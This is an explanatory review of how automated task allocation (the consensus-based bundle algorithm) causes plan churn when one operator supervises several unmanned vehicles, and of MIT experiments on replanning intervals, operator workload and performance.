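# Replanning frequency and plan stability when one operator supervises many unmanned vehicles

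## How automatic task allocation works and why plans keep changing

Task allocation is the assignment of tasks, such as searching an area or tracking a target, to particular vehicles, usually with an order and planned times. Software does most of this work when one person supervises several unmanned vehicles. These are aircraft, boats or ground robots with nobody aboard, which steer themselves and mainly need to be told what to do next. The operator watches a map, identifies what the vehicles find and approves the steps that require human judgement. The tasks and the available vehicles keep changing. A search finds a target that a vehicle must now track, the target moves, a task expires because no vehicle reached it in time, or a vehicle leaves to refuel.

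Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, report that software solves this kind of problem in seconds, while a human planner takes minutes or hours. The automated planner in their test system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could divide ten tasks among four vehicles in less than a second. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Real-time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, report an average of 2.4 seconds for a harder case with seven aircraft, sixteen targets and eight obstacles, on a computer that was modest even then.

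Software that can make a plan in a second can make a new one every second. Each new plan may bring a reallocation, meaning any change in which vehicle does which task after a plan is in place. The replanning interval, the time between occasions for reconsidering the plan, can therefore be very different for the algorithm and for the operator. In the MIT system, the vehicles' planner ran once a second, and the system could typically produce a new and supposedly better plan about every 10 seconds, a pace at which nobody can read and judge schedules for four vehicles for long.

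### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), the planner in the MIT system. Each vehicle builds a list of tasks and bids on each one separately, and the vehicles exchange bids until they agree on the winners, without a central auctioneer. The algorithm tries to maximize the team's total score while assigning each task to at most one vehicle and giving each vehicle no more than a fixed number of tasks. Even a single vehicle choosing its own tasks and route faces a problem related to the travelling salesman problem, so finding the best allocation in real time is impractical. CBBA instead looks for a good allocation quickly.

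In the procedure that Ponda (2012) describes in *Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams*, each vehicle keeps two lists of its tasks, one in the order it added them (the bundle) and one in the order it will carry them out (the path). It also records the highest bid on each task, the vehicle that made that bid, and the time of its latest information about every other vehicle.

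In the first half of a round, each vehicle fills its bundle alone. For every task not yet on its path, it tries each possible position and calculates how much the best one would add to the score of the whole path. This marginal gain is its bid. The vehicle skips tasks for which it has a record of a higher bid, adds the remaining task with the largest gain, and repeats the calculation with the longer path. It stops when the bundle is full or no remaining task has a gain above the recorded bid for that task.

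In the second half, vehicles within radio contact exchange their records. The highest bidder keeps the task, with extra rules that favour newer information where records disagree. A vehicle that discovers a higher bid on one of its tasks releases that task and every task it added afterwards, because the bids on those later tasks assumed a route that included the lost one. The vehicles then fill the gaps in their bundles and repeat the rounds until they agree. Under Ponda's stopping rule, the rounds end once the vehicles have exchanged records more than twice as many times as the network's diameter (the largest number of radio hops separating any two vehicles) without any bid changing.

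A small example with two vehicles and two tasks, adapted from Ponda with numbers added, shows how the rounds work. Vehicle 1 bids 10 for task 1 and then 9 for task 2. Vehicle 2 bids 10 for task 2 and then 9 for task 1. When they exchange bids, each finds it has been outbid on its second task and drops it. Neither can improve on its remaining task, so the auction ends.

Whether the vehicles settle on an allocation depends on a condition called diminishing marginal gain, which requires that a task never become more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has taken on other tasks. Suppose the condition fails. Vehicle 1 bids 10 for task 1, and having that task makes task 2 more valuable to it, so it bids 11 for task 2. Vehicle 2 likewise bids 10 for task 2 and then 11 for task 1. Each vehicle loses its first task to the other's higher bid, and the release rule makes it drop its second task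 too, leaving both bundles empty. Once each vehicle learns that the other has dropped its tasks, both rebuild the same bundles, and the cycle repeats forever.

An ordinary score that subtracts fuel from reward breaks the condition whenever tasks lie close together. Suppose two tasks are worth 10 points each and the score subtracts 1 point of fuel per kilometre. One task is 4 kilometres from the vehicle, the other is 5, and they are 1 kilometre apart. The farther task adds 5 points on its own, but 9 if the vehicle is already going to the nearer one. Ponda's early work restored the condition by calculating fuel from the vehicle's starting position, regardless of the other tasks on its path, but this makes the score less accurate. A later extension builds the condition into the algorithm so that designers can use any score.

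CBBA reaches a conflict-free result, in which no two vehicles hold the same task, if gains diminish in this sense, a chain of radio links joins every vehicle to every other, and the tasks and scores stay unchanged long enough for the bidding to settle. The vehicles can disagree about the state of the world, such as where a target is, because each needs only the others' bids and not the reasoning behind them. Under the same condition on gains, the total score is at least 50% of the best achievable. Results in practice are much better. Bertuccelli and colleagues report 93% of the optimum from earlier tests, and Ponda reports more than 90%.

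Those percentages apply to a plan's score and do not limit how much one allocation can differ from the next, so two successive plans could both score within a few percent of the best and share almost no assignments. The release rule can add to the difference, because losing one bid near the start of a bundle frees all the later tasks in it for reassignment. Researchers still build on CBBA. Guillet, Grand and Lesire, for example, have extended it so that one participant can bid on behalf of another, which allows any arrangement from full decentralization to full human control.

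### Where a changed plan comes from

*Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints* (Ponda, Redding and colleagues, 2010) gives four reasons to replan often: it keeps the planner's information about vehicle positions and radio links current, adds new tasks, removes finished ones, and limits the harm when vehicles behave differently from the planner's model of them. In the paper's simulation, six aircraft and six ground robots began with twelve aircraft tasks. Each of these, once begun, generated a rescue task for a ground robot, and another aircraft task appeared every 5 seconds. The planner ran every 2 seconds, so three replans in five had no newly arrived aircraft task to assign, and any reallocation in those rounds must have had another cause.

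New tasks are the most obvious reason plans change. Some come from the mission and others from the operator. In the MIT system, the operator could mark an area to be searched, which forced the vehicles to divide the work again. However, Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) found in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* that typically only a couple of vehicles competed for a new task while the rest kept their task lists.

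When a vehicle is lost, its tasks must be reassigned. It may have broken down, left to refuel or lost its radio link. A vehicle that has only lost its link may still be working, and Ponda and colleagues point out that the next replan may give its tasks to others, so that two vehicles travel to the same place. They measured the waste in flight tests with three quadrotors and three ground vehicles, whose radio range was a tenth of the greatest distance across the area. The team completed 22 tasks with no remedy, and 37 when a mission control centre divided the task list among the vehicles before they bid. Without the remedy, the team used 77% more fuel.

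Real movement of vehicles and targets changes the bids even when the task list and the team stay the same. Bertuccelli and colleagues describe a score of the form λ^τ × c, where c is the task's full value, τ is the time until the vehicle arrives, and λ is a number below 1. If λ is 0.99 per second, a task with a full value of 100 is worth 82 to a vehicle 20 seconds away and 67 to one 40 seconds away. A target that drives towards the second vehicle, or a detour that delays the first, can reverse that order, and the planner should account for the change.

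Noisy estimates also change the plan, even when the actual situation has not changed. A camera reports a target where there is none, or a classifier switches between hostile and friendly, and the task's score jumps. Bertuccelli and colleagues note that a planner that responds immediately to every reading tracks the sensor noise, as an overly responsive controller does. They call the result churning, in which assignments constantly flip and, in the extreme case, never settle. They add that continual reassignment may lead a human operator to make more errors. This is a reasonable guess, but their tests were simulations of aircraft and targets, with no operators.

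Late or inconsistent messages are the remaining cause of plan changes. The original form of CBBA assumed that all vehicles exchanged bids in step. Johnson and colleagues explain that this is hard to arrange over real radios because long rounds leave vehicles idle and short ones shut out vehicles that are slow to report. Their version lets each vehicle bid and listen on its own schedule, using time stamps on the bids and a table of rules to resolve contradictions. Under one rule, if vehicle 1 has recorded vehicle 2 as the winner of a task while vehicle 2 has recorded vehicle 1, the vehicle receiving the message clears its record of the winner and passes the contradiction on for others to resolve. The task may then briefly have no owner, even though nothing outside the vehicles' messages has changed.

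In tests by the same authors, eight vehicles negotiating over 35 tasks released together sent 956 messages, most of them in the first tenth of a second, and then stopped. When a further task arrived every 0.2 seconds, assigning each one took about 50 messages and less than a tenth of a second. When one arrived every 0.05 seconds, messages were almost always passing somewhere in the network, so each vehicle had to judge when its own task list had settled. Tasks would reach any operator much more slowly than this, so under good conditions the messaging alone should last only a moment, though it could continue for longer if links are long or unreliable.

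All of these causes look the same on a map, where the line to a target now starts from a different vehicle. The operator can find the reason if a new task has appeared or a vehicle is gone, but not if an estimate fluctuated or two messages crossed in transit. In those cases, the line may move back at the next replan. Plan churn is repeated reallocation of this kind, especially back and forth, that improves the plan little or not at all.

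### Measuring how much a plan changes

Plan stability is the degree to which a new plan keeps the assignments, order and times of the plan it replaces. The simplest way to measure it is to take the tasks that appear in both plans and calculate the share that switch vehicles. Including new and finished tasks would make a busy mission look unstable even if no task switched vehicles.

Suppose vehicle A is assigned tasks 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and vehicle B tasks 4, 5 and 6. After a replan, A has 2, 1 and 5, and B has 4, 3 and 6. Tasks 3 and 5 have switched vehicles, so two of the six tasks (33%) have been reassigned. Changes in order can be measured among the tasks that stayed on the same vehicle. A kept tasks 1 and 2 but reversed them, and B kept 4 and 6 in sequence, so one of the two remaining pairs has changed order. Changes in timing need a separate measure, such as the average number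 of seconds by which planned start times move in either direction, because every start can slip by two minutes without any task changing vehicle or order.

Reversals per minute should be reported alongside these numbers, because none of them distinguishes a lasting correction from switching back and forth. A reversal is a reassignment that returns a task to the vehicle that held it before the task's previous reassignment. If one replan moves task 3 from vehicle A to vehicle B and the next moves it back to A, that is one reversal.

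How often the operator has to consider a plan is separate from how often or how much the plan changes. A replan prompt, which signals that the planner has a new plan to consider, may arrive every 30 seconds and offer a plan almost identical to the current one. Vehicles may also swap tasks every second without any prompt being sent. The MIT system allowed such swaps by design. The operator approved the set of tasks (the strategic plan), and the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves (the tactical plan) and could change that division on their own.

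### Two allocations that are nearly equal

A small calculation shows how much change noise alone can cause in a plan, and how a longer replanning interval affects it. Suppose a planner chooses between allocation A, whose true value is 20.0 points, and allocation B, whose true value is 19.8. These values stay constant, but the planner has to estimate them. At every replan, it estimates both afresh and adopts the allocation with the higher estimate. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, independent of all other errors. Switching allocations carries no penalty.

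The estimated advantage of A then has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. The planner picks B, the worse allocation, whenever this estimate falls below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−0.2/0.71) ≈ 0.39, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two successive plans differ if the planner picks A and then B, or B and then A, which happens with probability 2 × 0.39 × 0.61, or about 48%.

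| Algorithm's replanning interval | Replans per minute | Changes of plan per minute | Time spent on the worse allocation | Average unbroken spell on the worse allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60 | about 28 | 39% | 1.6 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 2 | about 1 | 39% | 49 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 0.5 | about 0.24 | 39% | 3 minutes 16 seconds |

Lengthening the replanning interval from 1 second to 120 removes more than 99% of the plan changes, and an operator would surely notice the relief. But the planner chooses no better, because each decision still rests on one noisy reading of each allocation. It is wrong for the same share of the time as before, and for longer at a stretch. With only two allocations, every change after the first is also a reversal. To choose better, the planner would have to combine readings over time, as a filter does. A switching cost (a penalty for departing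 from the current plan) would reduce the changes without lengthening the interval.

In this example the errors lower the average score by only 0.4%, from the 20.0 points of a planner that always chose A to 19.92. If the true gap between the allocations were 2.0 points rather than 0.2, the planner would pick the worse one only about 0.2% of the time, and replanning every second would change the plan roughly once every three and a half minutes. Noise causes plan changes mostly when allocations are nearly tied, which is also when the choice between them matters least. Near-ties should be common in a team with similar vehicles, since two of them can often trade tasks with no effect on the score. Cummings and colleagues mention such swaps as something the vehicles ordinarily arrange among themselves.

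Real missions would depart from the assumptions in ways that favour frequent replanning and in ways that count against it. Sensor errors tend to persist from one second to the next, which means fewer flips at short intervals. An error also largely cancels if both allocations include the misjudged target at about the same time, because it raises or lowers both estimates. However, a vehicle that turns round halfway to a target has wasted the journey, so the loss from frequent flips would exceed 0.4%. If the true values change during the mission, a two-minute interval also leaves the vehicles following a plan up to two minutes out of date. The example excludes this effect by holding those values fixed.

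### The operator's side

Studies of how many of those changes an operator can tolerate rely on a few measures. One is situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor may know where every vehicle is but not what is likely to happen next if the plan on the screen is a poor guide to where the vehicles will be in a minute.

Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the planner. Researchers ask operators to rate their trust or infer it from behaviour, such as how often an operator accepts a proposed plan unchanged. The two methods can give different results, since a busy operator may accept a plan for lack of time to examine it.

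Utilization, the percentage of mission time that an operator spends on recorded tasks, is a measure of workload. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance could fall significantly once utilization passed 70%. They counted time spent creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving weapon launches, answering messages and working on the schedule, but not time spent monitoring. If an operator studies the map for half a minute to work out why two vehicles have exchanged targets, that time doesn't count unless it leads to a recorded action.

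## Experiments that fixed how often operators had to replan

Two experiments at MIT controlled how often an operator had to reconsider a plan. In the first, new targets, equipment failures and other outside events upset the schedule either 7 or 13 times in half an hour, and the operator had to repair it. In the second, software prompted the operator to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators did worse at the faster pace in both experiments. Neither experiment separated how often operators had to look at a plan from how much had changed each time they looked.

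### Seven or thirteen disruptions in half an hour

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the first experiment, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE). One person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves and started with a complete plan for 19 targets, each with a short attack window. If nothing went wrong and the operator followed the plan, every aircraft would reach its target 30 seconds before it was time to arm the weapons.

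Events then reduced that margin. A threat area could appear across a route, commanders could add or withdraw a target, the operator could be ordered to check the damage after a strike, or a fault could force an aircraft to return early. No software reallocated the targets. The operator had to redraw routes and move targets between aircraft by hand while also answering commanders' questions in a chat window.

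The slower session had 7 of these events, which came one at a time about every three minutes. The faster session had 13, largely because some came in groups of two or three within a minute. The spacing was otherwise roughly the same.

Twelve people took part, nine of them air force officers or members of an officer training corps, and each did both sessions. The experiment also compared four versions of a scheduling aid, with only three people using each. The simplest was a table of arrival times and deadlines. Another showed the same information as a coloured timeline. A third highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested postponing a target. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stepped in during a warning period of up to 30 seconds.

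Operators' performance scores fell at the higher tempo (p = 0.001). The score rewarded them for destroying targets, weighted by priority and difficulty, and penalized them for damage to the aircraft and late returns. Operators also rated their workload higher and took longer to answer the chat questions. They destroyed a total of seven targets that commanders had withdrawn, compared with one at the slower tempo. Each operator nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the faster session and two in the slower one, which explains only a little of the difference.

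Mitchell and colleagues also timed how long aircraft sat idle or did the wrong thing while waiting for instructions. They sorted this waiting time by cause: the operator was still working out what to tell that aircraft, was busy with another one, or had not noticed a problem. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of the waiting time at the slower tempo and 72% at the faster one. The share spent waiting while the operator dealt with another aircraft rose from 5% to 11%. The time lost while operators were working on the waiting aircraft did not increase significantly, even with nearly twice as many events. Operators were slower to notice that a plan needed repair, but could still repair it once they turned to it.

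Ratings of situation awareness fell as well (p = 0.002). The evidence was strongest for operators' ability to anticipate what would happen next (p = 0.004) and weaker for their grasp of the current situation (p = 0.065). Mitchell and colleagues first tried to measure awareness through the chat questions, but the answers did not agree with the observers' ratings, so they used the ratings instead. Cummings and Mitchell report the same statistics in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* but attribute them to the chat questions. The ratings are the more likely source, because the earlier account by Mitchell and colleagues explains the change of measure in detail.

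Observers based the awareness ratings on damage in threat areas, time lost and targets missed through inattention, and the share of disruptions that the operator dealt with successfully. Several of these also lower the performance score, so the drops in awareness and performance are partly the same result counted twice.

The aid that highlighted future busy periods was designed to reduce workload, but it produced the worst scores at the faster tempo. Operators who had it tried to smooth out the whole schedule, repeatedly asking for later attack times and neglecting what the aircraft needed in the next minute or two. Cummings and Mitchell point out that a busy period predicted within five minutes was very likely to happen, while one predicted 10 to 15 minutes ahead was much less likely. Under pressure, operators treated both as equally certain, so they put effort into a part of the plan that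 later events could easily overturn. Operators with the plain table asked for delays only when they were about to miss a deadline, and scored about average.

Each version had three operators, so one unusually weak or strong operator could account for a difference like this. The comparison between tempos is more reliable because all twelve people worked at both.

Some operators became overloaded, but only in the faster sessions. Cummings and Mitchell contrast two of them. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, took nearly five minutes to notice that one was circling a target, and missed six. In the slower sessions, operators had time to recover between events.

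When a disruption in MAUVE removed an aircraft's target or put a threat area on its route, the aircraft needed a new instruction that only the operator could give. Thirteen disruptions therefore meant more occasions for replanning, more changes to the plan and a harder mission, and any of these could have caused the fall in performance.

### How operators compared plans

The second experiment used MIT's Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (OPS-USERS), software that allocates tasks by having the vehicles bid for them through CBBA. "UxVs" stands for unmanned vehicles of any kind. The team consisted of a rotary-wing aircraft, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles searched for moving targets and tracked the ones they found. The operator identified each target, and the armed aircraft attacked hostile ones once the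 operator approved the launch.

When the planner proposed a plan, a button on the map turned green and flashed, and a sound played. Clicking the button opened the schedule comparison tool, which Cummings and colleagues designed so that operators could judge plans by looking rather than calculating. It showed three shapes side by side: grey for the current plan, green for the planner's proposal, and blue for a working version that the operator could edit. The upper part of each shape was a grid representing the area the vehicles would search under that plan. The lower part showed the percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks that the plan included. The best plan was the one whose shape had the most colour.

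The working version began as a copy of the proposal. To add a task the planner had left out, the operator could drag it onto a triangle marked "assign", and the planner would try to fit it in. If there was not enough time or fuel, or a higher-priority task was in the way, the task popped back out. Otherwise the blue shape changed to show the effect on the whole plan. The operator then accepted the proposal or the working version, or cancelled and kept the current plan.

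The designers had in mind an operator on the move with only a laptop, so in the experiment a single screen showed either the tool or the map. Operators could not watch the vehicles while considering a plan. Opening the tool twenty times in a mission would interrupt their view of the map twenty times, even if each decision was easy.

The shapes did not show which vehicle would do which task. Two plans that covered the same area and included the same tasks would look identical, even if every task went to a different vehicle in the second plan. This fitted the division of labour in OPS-USERS, where the operator approved only the set of tasks. It kept the comparison quick but hid how much a proposal changed the existing allocation.

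Normally the button turned green when the new plan's predicted performance was 10% higher than the current plan's. Cummings and colleagues note that planners of this kind count even a 1% gain as an improvement, although the people who depend on the mission may consider the two plans equally good. If the current plan scores 200 points, the planner ranks one that scores 202 higher, but the button doesn't turn green until a plan reaches 220.

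Small estimation errors would rarely exceed that threshold. In the earlier example of two nearly equal allocations, successive plans differed about 48% of the time with no threshold. With a threshold requiring the other allocation to look 10% better than the current one, fewer than 1% of replans would trigger a prompt.

The rule set a minimum gain for interrupting the operator but did not limit how much of the plan could change. A new plan could gain 10% by adding one valuable search and leaving everything else alone, or by sending every vehicle somewhere new. If a new plan reassigned the whole team for a gain of 3%, the button would not light up.

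### Twenty prompts or five

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested 31 people using timed prompts to replan. After about half an hour of training, each person did three 10-minute missions, one each with prompts every 30, 45 and 120 seconds, give or take a few seconds. The order varied from person to person, and the missions were different but about equally difficult.

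A new plan was typically ready every 10 seconds, but the software held plans back until the next prompt was due. At the 30-second interval, an operator received about 20 prompts per mission, and the software suppressed roughly two of every three plans. The number of prompts fell to about 13 at the 45-second interval and to 5 at the 120-second interval, where the software suppressed about 11 of every 12 plans.

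Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that prompts would not be this regular in actual use. Prompts would more likely come in clusters when several things changed at once. MAUVE's operators were overloaded when events arrived together, which suggests that clustered prompts might be harder to handle than the same number evenly spaced.

Faster replanning raised operators' workload and led to poorer overall system performance. The timer was only partly responsible, because operators could open the schedule comparison tool whenever they liked, and some ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own. Cummings, Clare and Hart found that these operators increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

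To see who had followed the timer, the researchers used statistical clustering to group participants by their behaviour. Nine of the 31 were "consenters", who looked at new plans when the system prompted them, as instructed. The other 22 were either "dissenters", who largely ignored the prompts, or "mixed consenters", who responded to some of them. The labels refer only to when people agreed to replan, not to whether they liked the plan. Consenters altered about 30% of the schedules the planner proposed.

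Consenters performed significantly better than the other 22 participants. They also played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. Someone who is quick with an unfamiliar display might answer the prompts and also run the mission well, without the first causing the second. The experimenters assigned the intervals but did not choose who became a consenter, so the gap is weak evidence that answering prompts on time improves performance.

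The planner scored every plan by a fixed formula that did not account for what the operator thought important at that moment. In an experiment with 30 people, Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, let operators choose during the mission what the planner should optimize. They rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could select several goals at once. When they could select only one, they did better on individual goals such as finding new targets, but some broke the mission's rules, for instance by destroying a target without permission. Neither version differed significantly from the fixed formula in overall system performance or workload. Letting operators set the planner's priorities may therefore raise their confidence without improving the mission's results.

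### The operator who accepted every plan

To find out how much a person adds to the planner, Cummings and colleagues later compared the nine consenters with a single operator who played a perfectly obedient human in 27 missions, nine at each interval. This operator opened the tool at every prompt, accepted the proposal unchanged, usually in less than half a second, and never asked for an extra search. This operator's results are therefore effectively those of the planner working alone.

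| Measure | Consenters compared with the always-accepting operator | Overall effect of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.171) |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.628) |
| Hostile targets neutralized | No significant difference (p = 0.974) | Not significant (p = 0.272) |

The consenters' advantage in finding targets was more than 20% at every interval. This was partly because each vehicle planned its search path only four waypoints ahead, since the computation grows exponentially with path length. A vehicle could therefore keep searching nearby ground while a promising area on the far side of the map went unvisited. A person looking at the whole map could create a search task there. People were also better at judging when to search an area again, since a moving target might have entered it.

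Once the operator had identified a hostile target, the rest of the attack followed fixed rules that left little room for improvement. Tracking also left little room, since 79% to 99% of the time the vehicles kept track of the targets they had found. The researchers detected no improvement in tracking from the operators' contributions.

The consenters edited the planner's proposals and added searches, while the always-accepting operator did neither. The 50% gain could have come more from the added searches than from the edited schedules. An operator who accepted every proposal but still sent vehicles to neglected areas might have found nearly as many targets, so the result is not good evidence against accepting the planner's schedules unedited.

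The nine consenters did worst at the shortest interval. They covered less ground when prompted every 30 seconds than every 120 (p = 0.002), and they found fewer targets (p = 0.046). Neither measure differed significantly between the 45- and 120-second intervals, so any benefit these operators got from slower prompting seems to have run out at around 45 seconds. These results are tentative because the overall tests (p-values in the table's last column), which combined the consenters' missions with those of the always-accepting operator, showed no significant effect of the interval.

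### Why longer intervals left more ground searched

In the always-accepting operator's missions, by contrast, the area searched rose steadily as the replanning interval lengthened, and by 120 seconds it was no longer significantly below the consenters' (p = 0.411). An operator who only clicked "accept" could hardly have been overloaded at 30 seconds, so the improvement must have come from the vehicles.

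Cummings and colleagues think the likely reason is that the vehicles searched when they had no other task. Vehicles could not start new tracking and attack tasks until the operator approved a plan that included those tasks. If the next prompt to replan was two minutes away, a vehicle that would otherwise have followed a target kept searching.

A simplified example shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose a tracking job takes a vehicle 30 seconds, and the next job comes up 60 seconds after the last one ends. The vehicle searches whenever it has no approved job. With instant approval, it would search for 60 of every 90 seconds, or 67% of the time. If jobs come up at random moments between prompts, they wait half an interval on average, which is 15 seconds at the 30-second interval and 60 seconds at the 120-second interval. The vehicle also searches during this wait.

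| Operator's replanning interval | Average wait for approval | Time spent searching | Tracking jobs in a 10-minute mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 71% | 5.7 |
| 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 80% | 4.0 |

The vehicle covers more ground at the longer interval because it does less of its other work. Area covered is therefore a poor measure of planning on its own, since a system that never released a tracking task would score highest.

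If this explanation is right, longer intervals should have worsened performance in tracking or in attacking hostile targets. The number of hostile targets neutralized did not differ significantly between intervals, so the experiment does not directly show such a decline. The effect may have been too small to detect in 10-minute missions, where a delay of a minute or so could still leave time for the attack. A longer mission with more targets would be a better test, since postponed work would have more time to accumulate.

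The consenters' advantage over the always-accepting operator in area searched also may not have shrunk at 120 seconds. It was significant at 30 and 45 seconds and not at 120, but this does not establish that it changed in size. Cummings and colleagues tested whether the effect of the interval differed between the two, and found no significant difference (p = 0.501). The data are therefore compatible with an advantage of the same size at all three intervals.

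### How far the interval explains the results

The consenters were busy for 44% of the mission on average, well below the 70% threshold for a drop in performance. The time they spent busy did not differ significantly between the three intervals (p = 0.080). Taken alone, these results might suggest that people can handle a prompt every 30 seconds with time to spare.

However, the researchers chose these nine people by how they had behaved during the experiment. In an extreme case, prompts every 30 seconds could overload 22 of 31 people, who would respond by ignoring them. Only the nine who kept up would count as consenters, and their workload would look acceptable at every interval because the selection had removed everyone who was overloaded. Cummings and colleagues remark that the lack of an effect is unsurprising among the top performers. The workload finding from the original experiment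 deserves more weight on this point because it did not exclude people who failed to follow the timer.

Nine people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a p-value of 0.080 is not far from the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test may have been less sensitive than the design allowed. Its reported degrees of freedom, 2 and 24, fit an analysis that treated the 27 missions as done by 27 different people. Each person did all three missions, and an analysis that accounted for this would ordinarily have 2 and 16 degrees of freedom. It would separate out differences between individuals, which often makes a small effect easier to detect.

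Because utilization excludes monitoring, it would also exclude any time operators spent finding the vehicles again on the map after each visit to the schedule comparison tool. Nobody measured this recovery time, but if it were 10 seconds a visit, 20 prompts in a 10-minute mission would take up 200 seconds, or a third of the mission, while 5 prompts would take up 50 seconds. Frequent prompting could therefore occupy much of an operator's attention without raising utilization.

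Neither experiment tracked how much the plan changed from one version to the next. For the comparison with the always-accepting operator, Cummings and colleagues measured area searched, targets found, time on track, hostile targets neutralized and utilization, but not how many tasks switched vehicles or how far their order and times moved. In MAUVE, Mitchell and colleagues counted disruptions and requests for delay, which are more closely related to plan change, but they did not measure how different the schedule was afterwards.

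The interval between prompts probably affected the size of each change as well as the number of prompts. Suppose a new task appears every 30 seconds. If operators are prompted every 30 seconds, each proposal has one new task to fit in, but if they are prompted every 120 seconds, each has four. Operators would face 20 small decisions in a mission at the shorter interval and 5 larger ones at the longer interval. If they did better with fewer prompts, they did so despite the larger changes, and the advantage might have been greater with small ones. It is equally possible that the interruptions did most of the harm and the size of the changes hardly mattered.

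The timer did not control changes between prompts. Whatever the prompt interval, the vehicles could swap approved tasks every second, so an operator in the 120-second condition might have made only five decisions and still watched vehicles trade targets throughout the mission.

Separating the two effects would take an experiment that varied both. At each interval, some operators would receive plans that kept most of the existing assignments, and others would receive plans of about the same quality that reshuffled them. The researchers would record the share of tasks that switched vehicles at every replan. They would also need to record when each person replanned, because most of the 31 participants set their own interval instead of keeping to the timer. Some left the green button flashing, and others opened the tool without a prompt.

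## Letting operators choose how often to replan

Most participants in the 2010 experiment did not keep to the timer, so the MIT researchers next let people set it themselves. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a new dial on the OPS-USERS map screen. Operators could use it to set the interval between replan prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, or to turn the prompts off.

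Twenty-nine people each supervised three 15-minute missions. Prompts initially came every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third, in an order that varied from person to person. All of them had used the system before without the dial, 16 in an experiment at least a month earlier and 13 in half an hour of practice just beforehand. No group did the same missions without the dial, so the study can't show whether having it improved anything.

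### Prompts and actual replans

A prompt only notified the operator. Clare and colleagues counted a replan whenever the operator opened the schedule comparison tool to look at a new plan, even if the operator then rejected the plan.

Operators could still ignore a prompt or replan without one, so turning the dial from 30 to 120 seconds removed three of every four prompts but no opportunities to replan. The vehicles could still trade approved tasks between prompts, but none would start a new search task without the operator's approval, so creating one was a reason to replan straight away. Turning the dial did not make the plan more stable. A separate rule, called a freeze horizon, is needed to keep assignments fixed shortly before the vehicles carry them out.

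Operators moved the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, and only two operators never moved it. Clare and colleagues averaged the prompt interval over each mission, weighting each setting by how long it was in force. For example, an operator who kept the dial at 30 seconds for 5 minutes and then at 90 seconds for 10 minutes would have an average of 70 seconds. They left out the 10 missions in which the operator turned the prompts off at any point.

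| | 30-second start | 45-second start | 120-second start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never moved the dial | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Median time-weighted prompt interval | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Mean time-weighted prompt interval | 65 seconds | 70 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Mean final setting, all operators with prompts on | 71 seconds | 81 seconds | 94 seconds |
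| Mean final setting, only those who had moved the dial (calculated) | about 105 seconds | about 112 seconds | about 83 seconds |

The starting interval had a significant effect on the time-weighted average (p < 0.001) and on the final setting (p = 0.041). Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, in which people choose values close to the one they are given. The medians of exactly 30 and 45 seconds are weak evidence for this, because they mostly reflect the 12 or 13 people who never changed the interval. The last row of the table recalculates the published averages without those people, and its final settings show no shift towards the starting value. Individual settings varied so widely that the differences within that row may mean little. The default seems to have mattered mainly because many people never changed it.

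Twenty-one people changed the 120-second starting interval, more than changed any other. Clare and colleagues suggest that operators could not wait two minutes between replans, perhaps because they were bored.

The starting interval had no significant effect on the average time between actual replans (p = 0.466). The averages may still have differed, but probably by much less than the 90 seconds between the two starting intervals. Operators' average replanning intervals had a standard deviation of 6.5 seconds after a 30-second start and 13.0 seconds after a 120-second start. With 29 people in each condition, the test would probably have detected a difference of about 8 seconds.

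Those standard deviations also show that the dial setting only loosely determined how often people replanned. In missions that began at 30 seconds, the time-weighted dial settings had a standard deviation of 68 seconds, about ten times that of the actual replanning intervals. If everyone had replanned only when prompted, the two would have varied by similar amounts, so people who chose long prompt intervals must have opened the tool many times without a prompt.

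Operators who set longer prompt intervals tended to replan less often. Clare and colleagues write that the chosen interval "aligned closely" with the actual one, but the correlation was only 0.325 (p = 0.004), which accounts for about 11% of the variation in ranks.

Each new search task called for a replan, but operators evidently had other reasons to replan too. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, built a computer model of OPS-USERS operators in which the number of replans was a fixed multiple of the number of search tasks. The model reproduced at most 4% of the variation in replanning over the course of a mission.

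### Why did the starting interval predict performance?

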